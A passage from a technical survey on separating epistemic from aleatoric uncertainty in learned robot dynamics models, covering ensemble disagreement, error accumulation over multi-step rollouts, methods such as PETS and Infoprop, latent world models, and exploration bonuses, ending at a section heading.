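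The regression evidence applies most directly to dynamics models, because the plain ensembles in the Wizgall benchmark are essentially the probabilistic ensembles used for dynamics, trained on the same likelihood loss. Two findings therefore carry over: small ensembles are imprecise, and disagreement follows posterior variance more closely than it follows the model's actual errors.

The very high correlations on ImageNet are less informative about dynamics models, because a classifier's class probabilities determine both of its estimates, whereas a probabilistic ensemble has a separate output for the noise. This may be one reason the ensemble's correlation was only 0.36 in the regression benchmark, though the data and the method of splitting the uncertainty also differed.

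The benchmark's true correlation of 0.42 does not apply to robots, because it depends on where the data lie. The benchmark picks its training inputs without regard to the noise, but a robot's controller determines which states the robot visits. A robot that avoids slippery ground collects few transitions there, so its model should have high epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for that ground. A robot that often crosses slippery ground may have a model that predicts the average effect very well, with low epistemic uncertainty but high aleatoric uncertainty. A correlation of 0.8 between the two estimates could therefore be correct for the first robot but indicate a serious fault in the second robot's model.

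The benchmark's tasks are also simpler than a robot's. They have one outcome instead of several state variables, and the true posterior treats the noise level as known. A robot's successive transitions come from nearby states, so they cover less of the input space than the same number of scattered inputs. Latent dynamics models have a further problem, because their disagreement is measured in the learned representation rather than in physical quantities.

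A simulator could supply the missing true values. Restarting it many times from the same state with the same action would give the true noise. To get the true epistemic uncertainty, the experimenter could draw unknown quantities such as mass and friction from a chosen prior, then update that prior with the recorded transitions, as with the vehicle's drift.

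## Which uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate

The usual rule is that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate and aleatoric uncertainty does not. The drifting vehicle obeys this rule exactly if we know that its noise variance is 0.01. After n observed steps, the variance of our uncertainty about the drift is

0.01 / (1 + n)

The 1 appears because our initial knowledge of the drift is as informative as one observed step. After 99 steps, the epistemic variance has fallen a hundredfold, while the noise variance has not changed. The first 9 steps remove 90% of the initial epistemic variance, and the next 90 remove another 9%.

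This calculation assumes that the drift is constant, that every step provides information about it, that we know the noise level and that we can compute the exact posterior. All four assumptions may fail for a robot with a neural dynamics model.

### How far the rule extends

*Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (Futami, Iwata and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the rule that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, for approximate posteriors. The average squared error of models drawn from a posterior equals the squared error of their averaged forecast plus the variance of their predictions. Subtracting the noise from this average gives the excess error, which is the sum of the averaged forecast's own excess error and the variance, neither of which can be negative. If the model family contains the true mean function, then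 under standard conditions the excess error is at most a constant times ln N/N^α, where N is the number of data points and α lies between ½ and 1. The variance therefore goes to zero as N grows. But it is only a lower bound on the excess error, because the averaged forecast can be wrong too.

For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi et al., 2025) found that when image classifiers were trained on growing subsets of the data, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty usually fell as a power of the dataset size. The exponent varied with the method and the training settings. The estimate rose with more data in one combination of dropout and an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, and it stayed flat when a language model already trained on a huge amount of text was fine-tuned.

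*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured how far the networks' predictions were from the correct probabilities, which the experimenters knew. This distance kept shrinking as a power of the dataset size even where the total loss had levelled off. A flat test loss can therefore mean that noise dominates the loss while the model is still learning. One architecture, MobileNet, got temporarily worse between about 2,000 and 10,000 images.

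### The noise estimate changes too

If we don't know the vehicle's noise variance, we have to estimate it from the scatter of the surpluses. More data make this estimate more accurate but don't change the noise itself. The typical error is 47% of the true value after 10 steps and 14% after 100. Likelihood training divides by n instead of n − 1, so its average estimate is 0.005 after two steps and rises towards the true value of 0.01.

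A network's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can still fall as data accumulate. In the earlier example of an ensemble whose members share an error of 0.3, the variance heads output 0.10. If more data reduce the error to 0.1, the output falls to 0.02. Rosso and colleagues saw the aleatoric estimate fall with more data in many of their experiments. This is consistent with the definition of aleatoric uncertainty, because uncertainty about the noise level is itself epistemic, but it means a falling estimate isn't necessarily the epistemic one.

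### Data from the wrong place

Every step of the vehicle depends on the drift, so every step helps to measure it. Young constructs a case in which the training data contain no information about the unknown quantity. The same can be shown with a robot that works in a yard and never drives onto a nearby ramp. In the yard, loose gravel turns the robot left or right at random. On the ramp, the robot either always grips or always slips, depending on the coating, and both are equally likely.

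The mutual information between the coating and the robot's first attempt at the ramp is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. All of the uncertainty about the outcome is epistemic, because anyone who knew the coating could predict it. A million more transitions in the yard would leave the uncertainty at 0.69 nats, since they would look the same with either coating, but a single attempt at the ramp would reduce it to zero.

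Young calls this result the non-partition theorem, because some uncertainty is neither aleatoric nor reducible by more data. Two common assumptions are therefore inconsistent: that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, and that epistemic uncertainty is the part that disappears with more training data. Measured by mutual information, the uncertainty about the ramp is epistemic. Under the second assumption it would have to be aleatoric, because more data would not remove it, but its aleatoric part is zero.

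One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts this, but points out that reducibility then depends on how the data are gathered as well as on the uncertainty. He therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only a different way of gathering data would remove. For example, a robot with high epistemic uncertainty about the ramp won't reduce it by collecting more transitions in the yard. It needs data from the ramp, so the uncertainty remains if a safety rule closes the ramp.

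Rare visits to the ramp reduce epistemic uncertainty slowly. If one transition in 10,000 is on the ramp, the expected epistemic uncertainty is still 0.63 nats after 1,000 transitions and 0.26 after 10,000. Deliberate visits reduce it much faster, even if the ramp is noisy. If each outcome there matches the coating only 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.37 nats and falls to 0.15 after one attempt and 0.013 after five.

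More data from one region can raise the epistemic term outside it. Young compared two models that behave identically in the region with data but differ elsewhere. As the number of data points grew from 2 to 32, the mutual information at a point outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The extra data made each model's forecast at that point more precise, so an outcome there would give more information about which model was right.

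### Adding a sensor

A new sensor can let a model predict variation it previously had to treat as noise, as with the drone in gusty air. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, accordingly calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only "given the current set of features".

Suppose gusts randomly push the vehicle forward or back by 0.087, which accounts for 0.0075 of the noise variance of 0.01. An engineer adds a wind sensor that outputs +1 or −1, but nobody knows which sign means a forward gust. The variance of the next position is still 0.01, because the reading can't yet be interpreted. However, only 0.0025 of it is now aleatoric. The other 0.0075 is epistemic, because someone who knew what the signs meant could predict the push. If we already know the drift, we can correctly infer which sign means forward from a single observed step about 96% of the time.

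Young gives an extreme version with no other noise, in which a sensor reading raises the mutual information from zero to ln 2. A jump in the epistemic estimate after an engineer installs a sensor means there is now something to learn, though the engineer might suspect a fault.

### Certain and wrong

If the slope of the vehicle's track varies, a model with a single constant drift has less uncertainty as data accumulate, but its drift estimate stays wrong. Suppose the drift is +0.1 in one half of the track and −0.1 in the other. With equal data from both halves, the estimate approaches zero. After 999 steps, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.003 for the drift, although the estimate is wrong by about 0.1 everywhere.

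If the model also learns its noise level, it estimates a variance of about 0.02 instead of 0.01, because the estimate includes the model's own error. *Position* argues that this kind of bias makes the widely used methods for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty fundamentally incomplete.

The problem is worst when the system has little noise, because model error then makes up most of the total error. *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime* (2024) studies fast substitutes for nearly noiseless calculations, such as simulations of atoms. With plenty of data, the standard uncertainty about the parameters vanishes but the prediction errors do not. The paper proposes a fitting method that accounts for model error, so that the spread of the parameters bounds the test errors. A small dynamics model trained on a noiseless robot simulator would have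 a similar problem.

Two papers partly disagree about how much this undermines epistemic estimates. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues, in reply to *Position*, that a model's spread can be trusted locally if the model meets a condition called epistemic calibration. But it proves that the spread of such a model cannot encode bias. Both papers therefore imply that finding an error shared by every model requires comparing predictions with outcomes.

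### Randomness from training

Ensemble members can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with missing data. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, separate data variability, which comes from having one finite dataset rather than another, from procedural variability, which comes from random starting weights and the order of the training data. Procedural variability can remain even with infinite data. For an ensemble of m networks trained on the same dataset, they show that

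variance of the average prediction = data variance + (procedural variance)/m

Suppose the data variance is 0.04 and the procedural variance, which comes from training randomness, is 0.01. Averaging five networks leaves a variance of 0.042. But the networks were all trained on the same data, so their disagreement estimates only the 0.01. Training each network on its own bootstrap sample makes their disagreement reflect both sources. An earlier draft, *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), concludes that if training randomness is the larger source, effort should go into better training rather than more data.

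Young uses a noiseless linear model with more weights than data points to show how arbitrary the size of the disagreement can be. Gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain. The others keep their random starting values, which cause all the disagreement. If the starting weights have twice the standard deviation of the correct prior, the epistemic variance is four times too large at every dataset size. The estimate still falls at exactly the right rate as data accumulate, so its decline is not evidence that its size is correct.

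Training can also remove disagreement between ensemble members that should remain. Suppose an engineer trains an ensemble on thousands of simulated yards, half of which have a slippery ramp. Without information about the coating, the best forecast is a 50% chance of slipping. If every member learns this forecast, the ensemble's disagreement disappears and all the uncertainty is classified as aleatoric. In Young's test of a similar case, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.37 nats throughout, but the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.23 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

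### Disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch noticed that disagreement can fade as models grow, even with the same data. He first showed this by treating whole ensembles as single members. He fitted ten ensembles to four points on a sine curve and compared their average predictions. As he increased the size of each ensemble from 1 network to 64, the disagreement between the averages faded. Averaging explains this, because the variance between averages of 64 independent predictions is 1/64 of the variance between single predictions.

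Kirsch suggests that a wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many units. In his tests on handwritten digits, the predictions of wider networks disagreed less, though their accuracy hardly changed and they detected unfamiliar images slightly better. Lower disagreement may therefore do little harm when a robot uses it to rank states for exploration, but it could make a safety margin far too small.

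Kirsch also cites a theory of infinitely wide networks in which, he says, all starting weights lead to the same trained function. This seems too strong, because the formula that Huang and colleagues derive from the same theory includes the network's random starting function. Ensemble members can therefore still differ away from the data unless their starting outputs are close to zero. Kirsch calls the connection speculative.

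Other results are mixed. Rosso and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate fell with size in image transformers. In another architecture, it rose with size under one method but not under dropout. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members nearly agreed even on shifted inputs where their errors grew.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared disagreement among ensemble members with the error that remains after averaging their predictions, which disagreement cannot detect. A tenfold increase in model size lowered disagreement by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the undetected error by about 32% to 53%, so disagreement accounted for more of the reducible error in larger models. In the small models that they trained themselves, disagreement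 changed little with more data after an initial phase, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that epistemic estimates shrink with data. None of these studies tested robot dynamics.

### Replacing the two-part view

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, argues that researchers should start from a decision rather than divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose an agent chooses an action and then incurs a loss that depends on the true outcome. Its uncertainty, h, is the expected loss of the best action given its current beliefs. With squared error, h is the variance of the forecast, and with log loss, it is the entropy.

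The useful quantity is then how much h should fall after m more transitions:

expected reduction = h now − average of h after m more transitions

The average is over the data that a particular policy would gather. For the vehicle after 9 steps, the expected reduction in variance is 0.0005 from 10 more steps and 0.001 from infinitely many. For the untested ramp, the expected reduction in entropy is zero if the policy stays in the yard and ln 2 if it tries the ramp. This removes the contradiction in Young's example, because whether the uncertainty is reducible now depends on how the data will be gathered.

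The expected reduction is hard to estimate because we don't have the future data. We have to simulate them with the current model and approximate how training on them would change the model. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that both approximations are likely to get worse as m grows. They recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of data rather than the uncertainty that would remain after an infinite amount.

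The main argument for keeping the two parts is that they take little computation. An ensemble provides both from a single set of predictions, without hypothetical retraining, so a controller can use them many times a second. Rosso and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but still find the estimates useful for diagnosis, and Christensen and colleagues found that a plain ensemble did very well on all three of their tasks. The two views are also closer than they look. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives an epistemic and an aleatoric term from an expected loss, and both can be computed without knowing the outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to use the split for routine decisions and to estimate the expected reduction before an expensive round of data collection.

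### Plotting the estimates against the data

An engineer can check how a particular model behaves by plotting both uncertainty estimates against the number of training transitions at fixed states and actions, including some that the robot visits often, some rarely and some never. The engineer can follow the experimental design of Rosso and colleagues, who trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, repeated each size ten times with different subsets and starting weights, and used logarithmic axes, on which a power law is a straight line.

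For a dynamics model, it would be better to start with a much smaller subset than a quarter of the data, such as 1/64. Going from a quarter to all of the data should reduce the epistemic variance only fourfold, and a single five-member estimate of that variance has a typical error of 71%. Averaging ten independent repeats lowers this error to about 22%. The subsets should be random samples of the whole log, because the earliest quarter may come from a different policy, which would mix the effect of more data with the effect of different data.

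| Pattern at a fixed state | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement falls, noise estimate stays level | The usual rule holds | Check the size of the disagreement against real errors |
| Disagreement stays high | No useful data for this state, or training randomness | Collect data there, or retrain on the same data with new starting weights |
| Noise estimate falls | The variance heads were counting model error as noise | Keep adding data until it levels off |
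| Noise estimate rises from near zero | Members memorised the noise in small datasets | Hold back some transitions for estimating the noise |
| Both level off, but errors are larger than they imply | The members share an error | Use a more flexible model or add state variables |

The number of weight updates can distort the plot. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger dataset means more updates, and these alone can reduce disagreement. The engineer should therefore also train on the smallest subset for as many updates as the full dataset receives.

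Young offers a formal test of whether data from the usual region can help at a state outside it. A significant fall in the true epistemic term shows that the data can help, but the test is inconclusive if the term does not fall, because learning may just be slow. The test requires an accurate estimate of that term, which an ensemble may not provide.

Repeated trials give an independent check. If the robot can return to the same state and take the same action 30 times, the variance of the results estimates the true noise to within about 26%. The difference between the average result and the ensemble's forecast shows any error that the members share.

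## Uncertainty over many predicted steps

The total uncertainty is often enough for planning one step ahead. Over many steps, the uncertainty due to noise and the uncertainty due to ignorance grow at different rates, so a planner that cannot tell them apart also gets the total wrong. For the two vehicles with identical one-step forecasts, the standard deviation of a prediction 25 steps ahead is 2.55 for the one with the unknown drift and 0.71 for the one with only noise.

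### Twenty-five steps of drift

Suppose a controller fixes 25 moves in advance and makes no corrections along the way. The drifting vehicle then misses its commanded final position by

25b + e(0) + e(1) + … + e(24)

The noise is independent at each step, so it partly cancels out. Its variance after 25 steps is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The drift b is the same at every step, so it contributes a standard deviation of 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. The two variances add up to 6.5, so the total standard deviation is √6.5 ≈ 2.55.

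Suppose a planner is given only the total variance of each step, 0.02, and treats all of it as noise. For step 25, it calculates a variance of 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. If a wall stands 3 units beyond the commanded final position, the chance that the vehicle would be past it at step 25 is about 12%. The planner calculates 0.001%, which is too low by a factor of about 11,000, even though its forecast for the first step was exactly right.

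Over H steps, the noise contributes a variance of 0.01 × H and the drift 0.01 × H². The drift's share of the total is therefore H/(H + 1), which is half after one step and 96% after 25.

The amount of data the vehicle needs also depends on how far ahead it has to predict. After n observed steps, the variance of the drift is 0.01/(n + 1), so the drift contributes as much variance to an H-step forecast as the noise does when n + 1 = H. For a 25-step forecast, this happens after 24 observed steps. The correct standard deviation is then 0.71, and the planner's original figure of 0.001% is now correct.

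Many controllers choose their actions by comparing rollouts, in which the vehicle's predicted position is never corrected with measurements. Errors can therefore accumulate over the rollout, whereas correcting the position after every step would keep the error to about that of a single step. A heavy vehicle may be moving too fast to stop by the time measurements show that it has drifted from its predicted path.

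### Errors that persist

Planners often make this mistake. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) point out that established Gaussian process prediction methods treat the model's errors at successive steps as independent. This amounts to treating all the uncertainty as noise, even the part that comes from constant but unknown parameters. In *The Past Does Matter*, Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022) likewise found that earlier work on how uncertainty grows along a trajectory had wrongly assumed independence.

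One of Hewing and colleagues' examples is close to the drifting vehicle, except that the state shrinks by 5% at each step, so old errors fade:

x(t+1) = 0.95 x(t) + θ + w(t)

Here θ is an unknown constant and w(t) is noise. In the long run, θ shifts the state by θ/(1 − 0.95), or 20θ, so it contributes a standard deviation 20 times its own. If θ were redrawn independently at every step, that factor would be only 3.2. Assuming independence between steps therefore understates the effect of θ about sixfold, even in a system that keeps returning towards zero. For the vehicle, the understatement grows with the square root of the number of steps.

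A neural network's error is rarely constant across the state space. The network may predict too far forward in one region and too far back in the next, so how fast the accumulated error grows depends on how long the robot stays where the error has the same sign. If the vehicle's drift took a new random value every five steps, the standard deviation at step 25 would be 1.22, and the chance of being past the wall would be 0.7%. Treating errors at different steps as independent is a good assumption only if the error changes substantially from one step to the next.

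Hewing and colleagues describe an exact way to sample trajectories from a Gaussian process. It draws the first predicted state from the model, adds this imagined transition to the data as if it were real, draws the second state from the updated model, and so on. In the vehicle example, an imagined first surplus of 0.12 would raise the drift estimate to 0.06, so the second step would tend to err in the same direction. Sampling many trajectories this way gives the correct spread of 2.55. The computation required rises with the cube of the number of steps, and according to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), sampling whole trajectories is particularly difficult over long horizons. A neural network would also need retraining after every imagined step.

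### One member per rollout or a new one at each step

Ensembles can keep errors consistent along a rollout with less computation. Chua and colleagues' controller, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), makes many copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward under the same candidate actions. At each step, it draws the particle's next state at random from one ensemble member's predicted distribution.

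In the first version, TS∞, a particle keeps the same member for the whole rollout. This assumes that the true dynamics do not change over time and that each member is one candidate for them. In the second, TS1, a particle gets a new random member at every step, which turns disagreement between members into something like fresh noise. Chua and colleagues note that with TS1 the particles cannot drift apart through the compounding effects of different members. A forecast should include those effects if the model's error persists.

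Suppose five members estimate the vehicle's drift as −0.14, −0.07, 0, 0.07 and 0.14, and all predict the correct noise. With TS∞, the particles form five groups at step 25, centred on the commanded position and 1.75 and 3.5 units to either side of it. Each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the standard deviation of all the particles together is 2.52. With TS1, the particles form a single group with a standard deviation of 0.70, about the same as the mistaken planner's.

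With TS∞, we can also split the variance at any step of the rollout. At step 25, the variance within the groups (aleatoric) is 0.25, and the variance between them (epistemic) is 6.1. With TS1, each particle has passed through several members, so we can't group the particles by member.

However, five members give only a rough estimate of risk. In this example, TS∞ gives a 17% chance of being past the wall instead of 12%. If the wall were 4.5 units away, TS∞ would give 0.5% instead of 3.9%, because even the member with the largest drift estimate stops well short of the wall. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that ensembles of five are too small for long rollouts, because compounding errors magnify inaccuracies in the posterior, and uses 100 members. It also normalises the network's hidden features, which limits how far the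 expected state can move in one step. This prevents predictions from growing exponentially, but they can still be wrong.

Many methods still switch ensemble members at every step, including MBPO, which trains policies on short rollouts, and its 2024 successor MACURA, by Frauenknecht and colleagues. MACURA ends a rollout when the members' disagreement about the next step passes a threshold. This works if a rollout moves from well-known states into unfamiliar ones. But the ensemble for the drifting vehicle has the same one-step disagreement everywhere, so a threshold would either end every rollout immediately or let them all continue while the position error grows.

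### How Infoprop splits a rollout

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop to track accumulated error. Infoprop generates artificial transitions for training a policy rather than forecasting risk. These transitions should resemble data from the real system, where repeated runs differ only because of noise, so Infoprop tries to remove the spread caused by model error instead of carrying it forward.

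For a single state variable, each step works as follows:

1. Every member predicts a mean and a variance. Infoprop combines them into one estimate of the real next-state distribution, called the signal, with mean m and variance v. The variance v is the harmonic mean of the members' variances, and members that predict less noise count for more in m.
2. The average squared distance of the members' means from m gives the variance of the model error, s².
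3. A randomly chosen member generates a candidate next state, c.
4. Infoprop treats c as the signal plus model error and estimates the signal from it. With K = v/(v + s²), the estimate has mean m + K(c − m) and variance (1 − K)v.
5. The next state in the rollout is a random draw from this estimate.

On the vehicle's first step, v and s² are both 0.01, so K is one half. If the candidate lands 0.12 beyond the expected position, the estimate is 0.06 beyond it, with a variance of 0.005. Over many draws, the variance of the next state is K²(v + s²) + (1 − K)v, which simplifies to v, the variance from noise alone.

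Drawing a candidate first, instead of drawing from the signal directly, gives Infoprop a stopping rule. The variance (1 − K)v measures how uncertain the real next state still is once the candidate is known. Infoprop converts this variance into an entropy, called the information loss, and adds up the losses along the rollout. The rollout ends if either the loss in one step or the running total is too high.

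Each state variable has its own limits, which come from the model's predictions on real recorded transitions. The limit for one step is the 99th percentile of the losses on those transitions. The limit for the total is 100 times the 1st percentile, so a rollout can last about 100 steps if they are all very precise, or fewer if they are ordinary. The rollout ends as soon as any variable exceeds either limit.

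### What Infoprop assumes

Frauenknecht and colleagues make two assumptions about the region where they use the model. The first is that the noise estimate is "consistent", meaning that the predicted variance is never below the true noise variance. This fails when ensemble members memorise the noise in their training data. The second is that bias is negligible, meaning that the ensemble's predictions are right on average. This fails when members share an error.

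The table compares forecasts for the drifting vehicle at step 25, with the wall 3 units away, and shows how much depends on the absence of bias. The last three rows use the five members above.

| How the rollouts are run | Standard deviation at step 25 | Chance of being past the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, one drift per rollout | 2.55 | 12% |
| One member per rollout (TS∞) | 2.52 | 17% |
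| New member at each step (TS1) | 0.70 | 0.001% |
| Infoprop | 0.50 | 1 in a billion |

Infoprop's spread of 0.50 is exactly what the real vehicle would show if it repeated the 25 moves many times. But the real runs would centre on 25 times the true drift, while Infoprop's centre on zero because the members' average drift estimate is zero. If the true drift is 0.1, the centres are 2.5 apart, or five standard deviations. Infoprop's rollouts are suitable as training data where the average prediction is accurate, but their spread does not measure risk.

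This explains why Frauenknecht and colleagues object that trajectory sampling with a new ensemble member at each step spreads predictions too widely, whereas Hewing and colleagues object that independent errors spread them too little. Frauenknecht and colleagues compare the spread with repeated runs of the real system, while Hewing and colleagues compare it with everything that might happen given what we know.

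The stopping rule also assumes that the predictions are unbiased. The variance (1 − K)v equals vs²/(v + s²), which stays the same if we swap the noise and the model error. At the noisy, well-known state A, v is 0.04 and s² is 0.0002. At the quiet, little-known state B, the values are reversed. The information loss is therefore the same at both states, although the members' predictions differ far more at B. This does no harm if the average prediction at B is correct, as Infoprop assumes, but if it is wrong, the rule does not detect the error.

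Variance heads tend to overestimate noise in unfamiliar states, which would make the rule safer. If they output 0.04 at B, the remaining variance would rise a hundredfold, to 0.02, and the rollout would be more likely to stop. The first assumption allows this error because it only rules out underestimating noise.

### Results with Infoprop

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested Infoprop on a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus the action and a little noise. They compared 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps with 1,000 real runs. The trajectory sampling rollouts soon spread much too widely, while the Infoprop rollouts spread only slightly more than the real runs. The researchers take this as evidence that both assumptions are reasonable, though a random walk is about the easiest system to learn without bias.

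They then used Infoprop to train policies for four simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real data for up to 100 steps, compared with limits of 10 steps for MACURA and 11 for MBPO. Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA and clearly better than MBPO, and its average rollouts were longer on every robot except the four-legged Ant.

On Humanoid, a harder task, learning became unstable even though the artificial data still matched the real data. A further test on Hopper also showed that better rollouts do not guarantee a better policy. A stricter one-step limit, the 97th percentile, produced the best data but unstable learning, while a looser one, the 99.99th, made learning steadier than the standard setting did. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the part of the program that estimates future reward overfits to the cleaner data.

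*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a stopping rule when training the dynamics model itself. It ends a training rollout when the estimated epistemic uncertainty is too high, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves, without a preset schedule.

Stopping a rollout early keeps bad predictions out of the training data, but it gives a planner no information about what happens after that point. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a short rollout can be useful without showing that a long-term safety condition holds. The safety filters that build on Infoprop, discussed under safe exploration, have to allow for this limitation. The survey also distinguishes a wrong uncertainty estimate from a planner that ignores a correct one, since the two faults can look alike from outside.

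### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

All these methods assume that disagreement is high where predictions are poor, but this can fail in latent dynamics models. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studis the recurrent state space model, the latent model inside Dreamer, a widely used program that learns to act from images. When a robot is running, each new camera image corrects the model's latent state, but a rollout has no images, so errors go uncorrected.

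Berger and colleagues trained the model on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and moving a cheetah, a hopper and a walker. They did five training runs per task. They also trained a separate ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and used the networks' disagreement as the epistemic estimate. From each run, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state.

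To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. The error grew over the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. In those from unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level, while the predicted body moved further from the real one.

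Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing rollouts back towards latent states that are common in its training data. The members' predictions from those states agree and may well be correct, but the rollout's state no longer matches the robot's. One-step disagreement measures uncertainty about the next transition from an imagined state, but doesn't show whether that state is still correct. The same fault may explain why the toy car's predicted images jumped from a hazard to a safe spot elsewhere.

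The comparison was an ordinary probabilistic ensemble that predicts the physical state of a simulated cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable, but disagreement among its members rose along with the error, which makes this failure easier to detect.

The rollouts also predicted too much reward on average. The reward predictions were accurate when images kept correcting the latent state, so the error came from the uncorrected rollouts. A trained policy often does the task well, which makes successful behaviour familiar. Rollouts that return to familiar states would therefore tend to look successful, and a policy trained on them could learn to expect rewards it would not receive.

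The evidence that error grows while disagreement falls is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Berger and colleagues measured both trends over 500 rollouts per task for each kind of start, and both versions of the latent model they tried behaved similarly. Their evidence for the explanation comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent space, which use the best training run for each task and which they describe as qualitative. The decoder's mistakes also add to the measured error, although its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts when images were available.

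Summing disagreement over the rollout would help with unfamiliar starts, because the total would keep the high early values. It would help much less with familiar starts, where disagreement is low throughout. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent model has to change. They did not test several complete latent models, each run separately for the whole rollout as in TS∞.

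### Where disagreement tracks error

Disagreement between predictors can still be informative about their error in latent models, at least over short rollouts. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested this on a simulated cheetah with PreJEPA, a family of five predictors that share one fixed image network but start training from different random weights. When the states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). With random actions, it was 0.027, and the interval included zero.

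Vakalis then varied separately how unusual the starting situation was and how unusual the actions were. The correlation between disagreement and error weakened as either became more unusual. Disagreement was therefore a good guide to error near the training data but a poor one far from it, where a warning matters most. The near-zero correlation under random actions means that higher disagreement no longer identified the worse predictions, though disagreement itself could still have been high.

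Two other families of latent models gave correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 across a mixture of usual and unusual conditions, so the result depends on the model. Vakalis tried adding a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement score. This slightly improved the ranking for PreJEPA, but the same formula slightly worsened it for the other two families. Vakalis recommends using plain disagreement by default and retesting any such correction before applying it to a new kind of model.

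Another of Vakalis's experiments suggests why a latent model's error can be hard to detect. Three models from the family with the 0.417 correlation could represent the cheetah's current speed, but their five-step predictions of how an action would change it were worse than predicting no change. The predicted change in the latent features as a whole was close to the real one. The error was confined to the small part that encoded speed, which pointed in nearly the wrong direction and was about twice as large as it should have been. A disagreement score averaged over all the features could easily miss this error.

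These rollouts lasted only five steps, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 50-step results in *Biased Dreams*. Vakalis found that PreJEPA's predictions moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the results did not meet the criterion set in advance for the full pattern of attraction. For planning, the difference between the two action sources may matter more than the horizon. A planner that searches over many candidate sequences will try actions that no trained policy would choose, and for those actions disagreement gave almost no indication of which predictions to trust.

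## Choosing which data to gather and which risks to avoid

A planner can add an uncertainty estimate to the reward to make the robot seek out uncertain states and learn from them, or subtract it to make the robot avoid them. Noise should count differently in the two cases, because visiting a state whose noise the model has already learned yields little new information, but the robot may still have good reason to avoid that state.

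### Three rewards for exploring

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for visiting a state, on top of any reward from the task. Suppose a robot can go to one of three places, and an exact posterior gives these figures for its next position there:

| Place | Noise variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corner | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.00005 |
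| Gravel | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Tiles | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

A bonus for total variance sends the robot to the windy corner. A bonus for disagreement between the ensemble members' means, which estimates the epistemic variance, sends the robot to the gravel. A bonus for information gain sends it to the tiles.

With the first bonus, the robot never leaves the corner. It already knows the average effect of the wind almost perfectly, so more visits leave the variance at 1. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an exploring agent stays in front of a television showing random static because it can never predict the next picture. A bonus for prediction error has the same problem, since the average squared error cannot fall below the noise variance.

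Neither of the other two bonuses sends the robot to the corner, but they divide its time between the gravel and the tiles differently. After many visits to a place, the epistemic variance there is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of visits. A robot that always goes where disagreement is highest keeps the epistemic variance equal in both places, so it visits the gravel 25 times as often as the tiles. Information gain depends on the ratio of epistemic to noise variance, so a robot that maximizes it visits both places equally often.

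With 260 visits in total, the disagreement bonus leaves an epistemic variance of 0.001 at each place, while the information-gain bonus leaves 0.0019 on the gravel and 0.00008 on the tiles. Both sum to 0.002. Splitting the visits in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, or 5 to 1, would minimise the sum, at 0.0014. The disagreement bonus is the better guide for a robot that needs the same accuracy everywhere.

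Maximising information gain can also waste visits on places with almost no noise. On a smooth rail with a noise variance of 0.000001 and an epistemic variance of 0.0001, the gain is 2.3 nats, four times the gain on the tiles. If positions are in metres, the robot would go there to remove an epistemic uncertainty of one centimetre.

### Why the information-gain bonus fades

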